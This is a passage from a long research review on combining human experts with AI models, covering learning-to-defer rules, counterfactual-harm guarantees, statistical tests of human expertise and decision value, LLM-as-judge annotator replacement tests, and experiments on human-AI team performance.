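In the Chaoyang rows, the third pathologist, who is right about 99% of the time, is the near-perfect expert whom the L2CU rule rejected. Adding this pathologist raised CL2DC's score by about four points. CL2DC can use such an expert without risk to the expert's answers, because it can let the expert decide a case alone.

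Having both the human-alone option and the joint answer usually helped. On Galaxy Zoo, when the model handled a large share of cases alone, removing the joint answer hurt more than removing the human-alone option. On MiceBone, where the annotators were right only 84% to 86% of the time, removing the human-alone option hurt more once the model handled more than 60% of cases alone.

The coverage target limits the total amount of human work but not how the system divides it. On Chaoyang, CL2DC tended to choose the most accurate of the three pathologists, who could end up with nearly all the human work. To prevent this, a hospital would need a separate limit for each person.

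### Limiting harm instead of rejecting strong experts

The L2CU rule rejects strong experts because the joint model might change their correct answers to wrong ones. A developer could limit that damage directly. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as a case where a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. L2CU's negative alteration rate measures the same thing.

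A team can be more accurate than the human alone and still harm some patients. In the faded-slide example, the model gets 40 clear slides wrong. If its errors are independent of the pathologist's, the pathologist would have got 34 of those right, but would have missed 114 of the clear slides the model gets right. Routing is therefore better overall but worse for the 34 patients whose slides the pathologist would have read correctly.

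Straitouri and colleagues study systems that show a person a short list of labels, called a prediction set, and require the person to choose from it. If the list omits the right label, someone who would have chosen it can't. Under certain assumptions, a developer can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system by counting how often people working alone gave a right answer that the list would have excluded. In their experiments, the settings that gave the highest accuracy did not cause the least harm.

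Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, let the person propose a set of labels first. The AI then returns a revised set that must meet two conditions:

P(AI's set omits the right label | human's set contains it) ≤ ε

P(AI's set contains the right label | human's set omits it) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits harm, and the second requires the AI to recover some of what the human missed. The best solution uses two confidence thresholds, one for removing labels the human proposed and another for adding new ones.

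They tested this on the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' study, with ε at 1%. At one of the milder levels of distortion, the most common human answer was right 92.6% of the time. The revised sets contained the right label 97.6% of the time and averaged 1.43 labels. Without human input, the AI's sets had to average 2.27 labels to contain the right one as often. The 97.6% is not an accuracy, because someone still has to choose when a set has more than one label.

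Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to conversations in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. After each case, the system learns the right answer and adjusts its thresholds, keeping more of the person's labels if it has just removed the right one. For any sequence of T cases, and however the person behaves,

share of cases with harm ≤ ε + (1 + η) / (ηT),

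where η sets the size of each adjustment. With ε at 5% and η at 0.1, this guarantees at most 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000, so it offers little protection early on.

The guarantee covers the AI's sets, not the person's final answers. To see whether the sets affected those answers, the researchers had 50 people estimate the number of shapes in a cluttered image, giving a range of three whole numbers, with one of three AI assistants. With one assistant, people whose range contained the right number dropped that range 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included the number, and 35.3% of the time when it didn't. Hard images could explain part of this difference, because they might mislead the AI and make people less confident. But people also dropped right answers more often with an assistant that had a looser limit on harm, and the researchers had assigned the assistants at random.

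Noorani and colleagues don't discuss rejecting experts, but a limit on harm could replace L2CU's entry condition. On CIFAR-10H, the joint model made only about 0.4% of correct labels wrong on average, so a limit of 1% would probably let it work with many of the people excluded by the entry condition.

The near-perfect Chaoyang pathologist is harder to accommodate, because the joint model helps only if it makes less than about 0.4% of this expert's correct labels wrong. A developer would need to see about 750 cases without such an error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, but L2CU's validation set for Chaoyang has only 80. With so little evidence, a sensible way to protect the expert's answers while still allowing some help is to let the joint model change a label only when it is extremely confident, or to have it flag the case and leave the label alone.

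### Who chooses the cases

In ordinary learning to defer, the router assigns the work and the person has no say. The pathologist in the example never sees the 800 clear slides, so nobody can catch the 34 errors that the pathologist would have avoided.

Straitouri and colleagues note that when people must choose from a prediction set, good results don't depend on their knowing when to trust it. People who are free to ignore the AI may do so at the wrong times. But the same restriction causes the harm that Straitouri and colleagues measure.

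Noorani and colleagues start from the view that people are accountable for the decision and should choose whether to consult the AI, how far to trust it and when to stop. Their method therefore makes no assumptions about what people do with the AI's sets. It also requires a person to work on every case, so it doesn't save time the way deferral does.

A hospital could compromise by letting the pathologist take back any slide the router assigns to the model. Taking back clear slides at random would lower accuracy, since the pathologist is right on 85% of them and the model on 95%. The option would be useful when the pathologist has information the router lacks, such as a patient's history of melanoma.

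## Statistical tests of what a human adds and of when a model may replace one

A pathologist may have useful information that a model lacks, such as a patient's history of melanoma, and still score lower than the model because of mistakes on other slides. Comparing their accuracy scores would not reveal that information. Some statistical methods test for it directly, and others measure whether it would change a decision. A separate group of tests is used to decide whether a model can replace human annotators on tasks with no answer key.

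### Swapping decisions between similar patients

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example of a poor forecaster with valuable information. An outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. An algorithm sees only X but uses it perfectly. An expert sees both, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and is a little erratic. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than the expert, yet the expert's forecasts contain information about U that no algorithm limited to X could supply.

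Their test looks for this kind of information by comparing cases that are the same as far as the algorithm can tell. If the expert uses nothing beyond X, it is a matter of luck which of two patients with the same X gets which prediction. Swapping the two predictions should then be as likely to remove errors as to add them. The test has four steps:

1. Pair the cases whose recorded features are most alike.
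2. Count the expert's errors on the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the expert's two predictions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step about 1,000 times. The p value is roughly the share of repetitions with fewer errors than the original, with ties broken at random.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or die within 30 days, and each discharge as a prediction that the patient would stay well enough not to return within 30 days. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine characteristics such as blood pressure and hemoglobin.

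| Who decides | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Admitted, among patients with a bad outcome | Discharged, among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score (admit above 1) | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score (admit above 7) | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

With either cutoff, the replacement rule would set the physicians aside and the L2CU rule would admit them.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. Only 44 pairs could affect the result, because swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if they admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of the 44, the physicians had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. Luck would almost never produce such a split (p < 0.001), so the physicians must have used something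 that the score leaves out. The test can't identify what that was, but it may have been whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

This result doesn't depend on how bad a missed patient is compared with a needless admission, because each of the 44 swaps adds or removes one error of each kind. The accuracy comparison depends heavily on how those two harms compare. The higher cutoff is the most accurate policy in the table, but it would send home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome.

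The test's main practical drawback is that it needs many pairs. With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p value was 0.061, above the usual 5% threshold. L2CU's validation set of 200 images would provide at most 100 pairs, so a developer using it could easily fail to detect a useful person. The hospital study also pooled many physicians' decisions, whereas an entry condition applies to one person at a time.

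A positive result also applies only to algorithms that use the same features. A model with access to the patients' medication lists might make the physicians' extra information redundant. To test a person against one particular model, a developer can pair cases by the model's output instead of by their features.

Another problem is that a prediction may influence the outcome. An admitted patient is more likely to get an urgent procedure than one at home, which could make the physicians look more perceptive than they were. In these hospitals, a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

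### Cases that a set of models cannot tell apart

No two X-rays are identical, so pairing doesn't work well for images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of cases in which a whole set of models has almost no ability to separate one outcome from the other. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

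where Y is the true outcome and α is a small number. Within such a group, the models' predictions are nearly unrelated to the truth. If a person's predictions are related to it, the person is contributing something that none of the models can. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple formula based only on the person's prediction Ŷ then has a lower average squared error in that group than any of the models, by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

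They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to spot atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists' and models' results did not clearly differ. But on 148 of the X-rays, all eight models answered "atelectasis", so none of them could separate the patients with atelectasis from those without it. On those X-rays, all three radiologists scored higher than the models on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer.

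The advantage almost disappears if accuracy is the measure. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis, which gives these counts:

| Reader | Right on the 106 with atelectasis | Right on the 42 without | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

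Radiologist 2 was the best at recognizing healthy patients, but a hospital that used this radiologist's answers instead of the models' would make nine more errors. The radiologists had information that the models lacked, but too little to improve many decisions. They saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the images differently, and a better model might learn to do the same.

In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the most accurate of four sets of participants. Yet among photographs with similar model scores, the guesses of all four sets were related to the outcome. The replacement rule would have discarded this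 information. However, the comparison was with shallow decision trees, and a model that used the photographs themselves might have made the guesses unnecessary.

### When the information would change a decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a person's information is worth paying for only if it would change what somebody does. They measure this with boundary regret, the expected loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing from the human:

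BR(x, h) = V(b) − r · b

Here x is the case, h is the human's answer, and b lists the probabilities of the possible truths given both the model's output and h. V(b) is the expected reward of the best action under b. The second term is the expected reward, also under b, of the action that would be chosen using the model's output alone, and r lists that action's reward for each possible truth.

In the example of Radiologist 1 and the 148 X-rays, the two possible actions are to diagnose atelectasis or rule it out. Suppose a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Based on the models alone, each patient has a 71.6% chance of atelectasis, so the best action is to diagnose it.

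| Radiologist 1's answer | X-rays | Chance of atelectasis afterwards | Expected reward for diagnosing | Expected reward for ruling out | Boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 113 | 78.8% | 0.788 | 0.212 | 0 |
| No atelectasis | 35 | 48.6% | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.029 |

Averaged over all 148 X-rays, boundary regret is about 0.007, which is the one additional correct answer in the earlier table.

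Shah and colleagues prove that this average always equals the value of consulting the human. The chances of 78.8% and 48.6%, weighted by how often each occurs, average back to 71.6%. Someone who hears the radiologist's answer but diagnoses atelectasis anyway does exactly as well on average as someone who never asked. All of the value comes from cases where the answer changes the action.

The value also depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. With two actions, it is best to diagnose the disease when its probability is above

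cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed disease).

This threshold is 1/2 if the two errors are equally bad, 1/6 if a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, and 5/6 if a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed disease. Radiologist 1's answers move the chance of atelectasis to either 48.6% or 78.8%. Both are above 1/6 and below 5/6, so the radiologist's answer would never change the decision when one error is five times as bad as the other. The hospital would then gain nothing by asking, even though the radiologist is equally skilled in all three cases.

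Shah and colleagues looked for this effect in 500 chest X-rays read by five radiologists for five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. A neural network supplied the initial probabilities, and a statistical model estimated how much each radiologist's answer should change them. The correct answer was the majority vote of the other four radiologists. Within each pair, they measured the correlation between how much a reading improved the predicted probability and the reading's boundary regret.

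| Costs | Average correlation | Pairs with any decision value | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| Missed disease five times as bad | −0.051 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| False alarm five times as bad | −0.112 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

If false alarms are five times as bad, almost none of the strongest disagreements between the network and the radiologist would lead to a different decision. These are the tenth of cases in which the network gave the radiologist's answer the lowest probability, and a hospital might think they most deserve a second look.

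The correlation of −0.112 comes from only seven pairs, so its sign means little. The other 18 pairs had no decision value at all, which is more informative. Repeating the analysis with six networks and eight radiologists gave correlations of +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056. The middle one changed sign, but readings were still clearly correlated with decision value when costs were equal and essentially uncorrelated with it when false alarms were costly.

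Another test used CIFAR-10H, with yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat. Even with equal costs, 96.2% of the strongest disagreements had no decision value. However, people and accurate classifiers answer such questions differently on far fewer than a tenth of the images, so in most of the "strongest disagreements" they probably gave the same answer.

### Choosing which cases to review

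A hospital may have time for a radiologist to review only one X-ray in ten. Shah and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which cases to review, including one based on expected boundary regret. For each case, this method predicts how likely each possible answer from the radiologist is and how much that answer would be worth. They measured the average gain in reward per case, compared with no review, when the radiologist reviewed 10% of cases. A correct decision earned 1, or 5 if it avoided the more serious kind of error.

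| How the hospital chooses cases | Equal costs | Missed disease five times as bad | False alarm five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Expected information from the reading | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| At random | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

Choosing the cases in which the radiologist would add the most information was only slightly better than choosing at random. Boundary regret did best when costs were equal, but otherwise had little or no advantage over picking cases near the threshold, a method that needs no data about the radiologist.

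The study also included learning to defer. With equal costs, one version gained only 0.029, while another, based on a small decision tree, gained 0.080. The optimal deferral rule would choose the same cases as boundary regret, so the differences reflect how well each method learned from a few hundred X-rays.

The gains are large partly because the network was weak. With equal costs, reviewing a random half of the cases raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, so reviewing all of them would have raised it by about 40. The network alone must therefore have been right at most about 60% of the time. The radiologists were almost certainly more accurate, in which case the replacement rule would keep them and the L2CU rule would reject them. The same radiologists should add less to a better model.

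The method also depends on weighting errors correctly. The researchers chose cases as if all errors were equally bad, then scored the results as if a missed disease were five times as bad. For budgets of up to 20%, they chose none of the cases that the correct weights would have selected. Inaccurate probabilities matter too. In one simulation, changing the model's odds by a factor of about 2.7 made roughly half of the cases with no decision value appear to have some.

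A hospital could turn boundary regret into an entry condition by adding it up over the cases a person would see in a typical month and comparing the total with the cost of that person's time. This condition would count what the person adds to the model, which neither the replacement rule nor the L2CU rule does. But the total is an upper limit on that contribution, because it assumes that whoever makes the final decision gives the person's answer exactly the right weight.

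### Replacing annotators without an answer key

Some tasks, such as rating how supportive a chatbot's reply is or choosing the better of two summaries, have no correct answer apart from what people think. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a language model can replace people in such tasks. The test requires at least three human annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

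The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and ρ_human the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both. The model beats the annotator if a significance test supports

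ρ_model > ρ_human − ε.

The margin ε accounts for a model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The winning rate is the share of annotators that the model beats, after correcting for multiple comparisons. A model with a winning rate of at least 0.5 passes and may replace the annotators.

The margin therefore favors the model most when it would replace experts, since their time costs the most. Suppose an expert agrees with colleagues more than the model does on 30% of items, and the model agrees with them more on 15%. Given enough items, the model would still beat the expert on this test. Calderon and colleagues say researchers can choose other margins if they justify them, and a hospital would probably want a much smaller one.

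On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, passed with at least one prompting method. Within the dataset of skin lesion images, the models passed for features related to color but struggled with those related to shape, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. A single result for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

Like the replacement rule, the Alternative Annotator Test is used to decide whether a model may replace a human, but it measures agreement with other annotators instead of accuracy. It requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is inconvenient on crowdsourcing platforms, where a worker may label only a handful and then leave.

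Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement by comparing panels instead of individuals. For each item, their test draws three human labels at random, then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three with the model's label. It measures agreement within each set of panels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It repeats this several hundred times with resampled items and labels. With panels of three, the model passes if

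agreement with the model included > human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

in at least 95% of the repetitions. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, the margin is 0.04, so agreement with the model included has to stay above 0.56.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. With the best prompting method for each pair, the number rose to 95. Some of that increase may be luck, because each model had several attempts at the same items. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at assigning star ratings to restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was.

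About 100 items were often enough. The typical model needed an average of 111, but this counts only the datasets on which the model passed with 300 items.

CIFAR-10H has correct answers, so the test's results can be checked against accuracy. The average annotator was right on 94% of the images used. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. On these images, the test was therefore a good substitute for the replacement rule. It also has the rule's main weakness, which is that a model that can stand in for an annotator might still do better with the annotator's help.

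### Shared mistakes and minority views

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer. This is a reasonable goal if the majority is usually right, but the test can reward a model for sharing the majority's mistake. Suppose three out of four pathologists misread a rare tumor in the same way, and so does the model. When the test leaves out the fourth pathologist, who read it correctly, the model agrees with all three of the others and the fourth pathologist agrees with none, so the test counts a win for the model. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect shared mistakes either.

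A model can also pass because one answer is very common. In a dataset of ratings for machine-written summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, passed on factual consistency because it gave the top score about as often, although its ratings across the whole dataset correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving rare labels more weight.

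Poor annotators make both tests less meaningful. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass their test once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2.

Both tests compare the model with the pool as a whole, so a large group of annotators can outweigh a small one. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views of the correct answer. A model that followed the smaller group's view rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer random errors than the annotators did.

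They found some sign of this in real data, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed the test when it included all the annotators. When the researchers ran it separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx annotators, but only narrowly, and each model had 13 chances to fail. This is weak evidence of a real difference between groups, but the pooled test could not have shown one at all.

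Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version of the test for studies in which disagreement matters. A model fails this version if it makes labels noticeably more or less uniform than people's.

### One annotator, several verdicts

Ana, an imagined annotator, checks messages for fraud at a company that can block or deliver each one. She and a model have both assessed the same 1,000 messages, and later investigations showed which were fraudulent. The model gave 800 of the messages a 10% chance of fraud and 200 an 80% chance, and both figures were accurate.

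| Model's estimate | Frauds Ana flagged | Frauds Ana missed | Genuine messages Ana flagged | Genuine messages Ana cleared | Chance of fraud if Ana flags | Chance of fraud if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 32 | 72 | 648 | 40% | 5% |
| 80% | 128 | 32 | 16 | 24 | 89% | 57% |

Ana is right on 848 messages. The model is right on 880 if the company blocks every message that is more likely than not to be fraud.

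For the swap test, the company could form 500 random pairs of messages with the same model estimate. Swapping Ana's answers would add errors in about 54 pairs and remove them in about 5, which is overwhelming evidence that she has information the model lacks. But if both kinds of error are equally bad, her answer never moves the chance of fraud across 50%, so her boundary regret is zero.

Suppose also that three of Ana's colleagues labeled the same messages. Ana and the model disagree on 176 of them, and most of her colleagues side with the model on 110 of these, so the model beats Ana in the Alternative Annotator Test even without a margin. If it also beats one of her colleagues, its winning rate is 0.5 and it passes. The disagreements include the 48 frauds that Ana caught and the model missed, and each one that her colleagues also missed counts against her.

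| Rule or test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement rule | Sets Ana aside |
| L2CU rule | Admits Ana |
| Swap test | Ana has information the model lacks |
| Boundary regret, equal costs | Her information never changes a decision |
| Boundary regret, missed fraud five times as bad | Her information changes 120 decisions for the better on average |
| Alternative Annotator Test | The model may replace Ana and her colleagues |

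If a missed fraud is five times as bad as blocking a genuine message, the threshold for blocking drops to a 1 in 6 chance of fraud. The company should then block the 120 messages that the model considered safe but Ana flagged. This stops 48 frauds but also blocks 72 genuine messages, so the net benefit equals avoiding 168 wrongly blocked messages (5 × 48 − 72). The company should block the 200 messages with an 80% estimate whatever Ana says, so it should give her only the other 800. Her work is worth paying for if checking a message costs less than about a fifth of the harm from wrongly blocking one.

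## Experiments on teams where the model is the more accurate partner

Ana's company could get the full value of her answers because it used a formula to combine them with the model's. In most experiments, people instead see the model's answer and then make the decision themselves. When the model is the more accurate partner, these teams usually do worse than the model alone.

That result supports the replacement rule, but it has three possible explanations. The person may have nothing to add to the model's answers, may have something to add but use the model's advice badly, or may be working with a poor interface. Only the first is a reason to exclude the person, while the other two are reasons to change how the person and the model work together.

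### Teams compared with their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

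| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) | 95% confidence interval | Replacement rule | L2CU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | | |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 | Keeps the human | Rejects the human |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | Sets the human aside | Admits the human |

On these averages, the replacement rule would have led to good choices in both situations, while the L2CU rule would have rejected the people whose teams did best. The L2CU rule would also have admitted the people in the last row, but we can't tell from these results whether that would have been a mistake. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, whereas in L2CU the joint model makes it.

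The AI's advice helped the people it outperformed. With it, they did better than people alone by 0.74 standard deviations but worse than the AI by 0.54. Very roughly, the advice closed three-fifths of the gap.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on two of them. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so applying the replacement rule would have raised accuracy by four percentage points. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They would have stayed on the team under the replacement rule, but under the L2CU rule they would presumably have worked alone, at 81%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible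 explanation is that the people judging reviews had little to add, since they were right only 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

Many teams can succeed even when the average effect is negative. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Each result is also an average over participants, so an experiment in which the typical participant did worse than the AI may well have included some who did better.

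The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. Whichever of the human and the AI scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck, which makes the benchmark for the team a little too high, especially when their scores are close.

Teams did worse than their better member alone on decisions (−0.27). On tasks such as writing or making images, the estimated effect was positive but uncertain (+0.19, with an interval that includes zero). Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better. The results may also be out of date, since the experiments mostly used systems older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

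Experiments with generative AI have since shown a similar loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses a system of AI agents to find new papers and extract their data. By October 26, 2026, the system had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of these came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the team performed on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than its better member, or 0.20 without the outliers. This average combines teams where the human was stronger with teams where the AI was, so it doesn't directly estimate what the replacement rule would gain. Teams that divided up the work did better than those that didn't, but this is only a correlation.

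The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted data could be wrong. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. Many medical studies can't test the replacement rule because they leave out one of the three comparisons. For example, the review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports that clinicians detected 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it, but this doesn't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

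Other studies compare the model with people working without it. Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a test of an AI system on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who worked without search engines or colleagues. The comparison didn't measure how they would have done with the AI's help, so a hospital that applied the replacement rule to these scores wouldn't know whether it was giving up a more accurate team.

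### Why a better model is easier to spoil

The arithmetic of L2CU's alteration rates also works in reverse, when a person can overrule a model. If the model has accuracy A, and the person corrects a share R of its errors and changes a share S of its right answers to wrong ones, the team beats the model only if

S < R(1 − A) / A.

As the model improves, it makes fewer errors for the person to correct and gives more right answers for the person to spoil. For a person who corrects 40% of the model's errors, the limits are as follows:

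| Model's accuracy | Largest share of its right answers the person can spoil without lowering accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 17% |
| 85% | 7% |
| 95% | 2% |

A person who changes 5% of the model's right answers to wrong ones would raise accuracy by 1.75 percentage points with the 85% accurate model but lower it by 2.75 points with the 95% accurate one. So the same person, with no change in skill, can improve a weaker model's results but worsen a stronger one's. This may explain part of the pattern in the meta-analysis, even if weaker people are no worse at judging when to trust an AI.

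Margondai and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect without removing it. This drop is a serious harm compared with letting radiologists read alone. Replacing them would still have been worse on these cases, because an AI working alone would have got every one wrong. The radiologists' R was therefore between 20% and 45%. To decide whether to keep them, a hospital would also need to know S, which depends on how often they overrule correct suggestions.

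R can fall as the model improves, because people may stop looking for errors. In another experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated resumes less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The loss presumably came from how the recruiters used the AI, not from a change in their skill at reading resumes.

### People who never learn whether the AI was right

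People can't easily judge when to overrule an AI if they never see its mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see what chances participants had to learn. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any such feedback.

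| Conditions | Team compared with its better member (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations seemed to help only when people could find out whether the AI had been right, but the estimates are uncertain, and the last row is based on just 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

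Feedback could also have a more limited effect than the table suggests. In three studies with data on every trial, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about its quality. That would bring a weak team closer to the AI's accuracy. But a person who learns to follow the AI every time cannot make the team more accurate than the AI alone, so the replacement rule would save that person's time without reducing accuracy.

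### Workers who hid their reliance on the AI

People may also ignore good advice because of how following it looks. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labor market, to each sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. The images and the AI's answers came from Steyvers and colleagues' study. Workers chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

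No worker's first answers were more accurate than the AI's, so the replacement rule would have excluded nearly all of the workers, while the L2CU rule would have admitted them.

An evaluator scored the workers, who knew that a good score could lead to another job at double the pay. For a random third of the workers, the evaluator saw only the accuracy of their final answers. For the rest, the evaluator also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

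| Outcome | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who reached the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The small difference in first answers could easily be due to chance. An entry condition based on unaided accuracy would have treated the two groups alike, even though one produced noticeably better teams.

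The workers whose reliance was visible didn't become more selective about when to follow the AI. Almog undid 14% of the private group's switches at random, which lowered that group's reliance to the visible group's level. The private group's gain from the AI's advice fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's gain of 20.3.

The workers had some reason to worry. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate other people's results, they marked people down for relying on the AI, even though the raters earned more by picking the most accurate colleagues. Three extra switches lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew their good track record did not help.

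On average, the AI alone would have beaten both groups, by about 6 and 9 points. But the workers could still have helped. In the private group, the worker's first answer matched the AI's on about 52 of every 100 images, so both could have been right on at most 52. The worker was right on 55 and the AI on 85, so only the worker was right on at least 3 images and only the AI on at least 33. Always choosing the correct answer when either had given it would have been right on at least 88.

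Nobody could choose perfectly, and the possible gain is only three points, which would require a worker to find those 3 images among 48 disagreements. Still, it means these workers had something to add. Steyvers and colleagues had already shown that a program could usefully combine people's labels with a network's on these images.

Identifying the workers who could beat the AI is harder. With only 50 images, a worker had to get at least 43 right to reach 85%. If every worker in the private group had a true accuracy of 79.1%, about 15% would still reach that mark by luck, so chance could account for more than half of the 24.7% who did. If an employer kept only those workers, many of them would fall below the AI on the next batch.

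A simple remedy for the visibility problem is to show evaluators only the accuracy of the final decisions. That may be difficult in a hospital, which could have good reasons to track how often each doctor overrules an AI, such as catching doctors who approve everything. But the tracking could lead doctors to overrule answers they should have accepted.

### Physicians, GPT-4 and the same six cases

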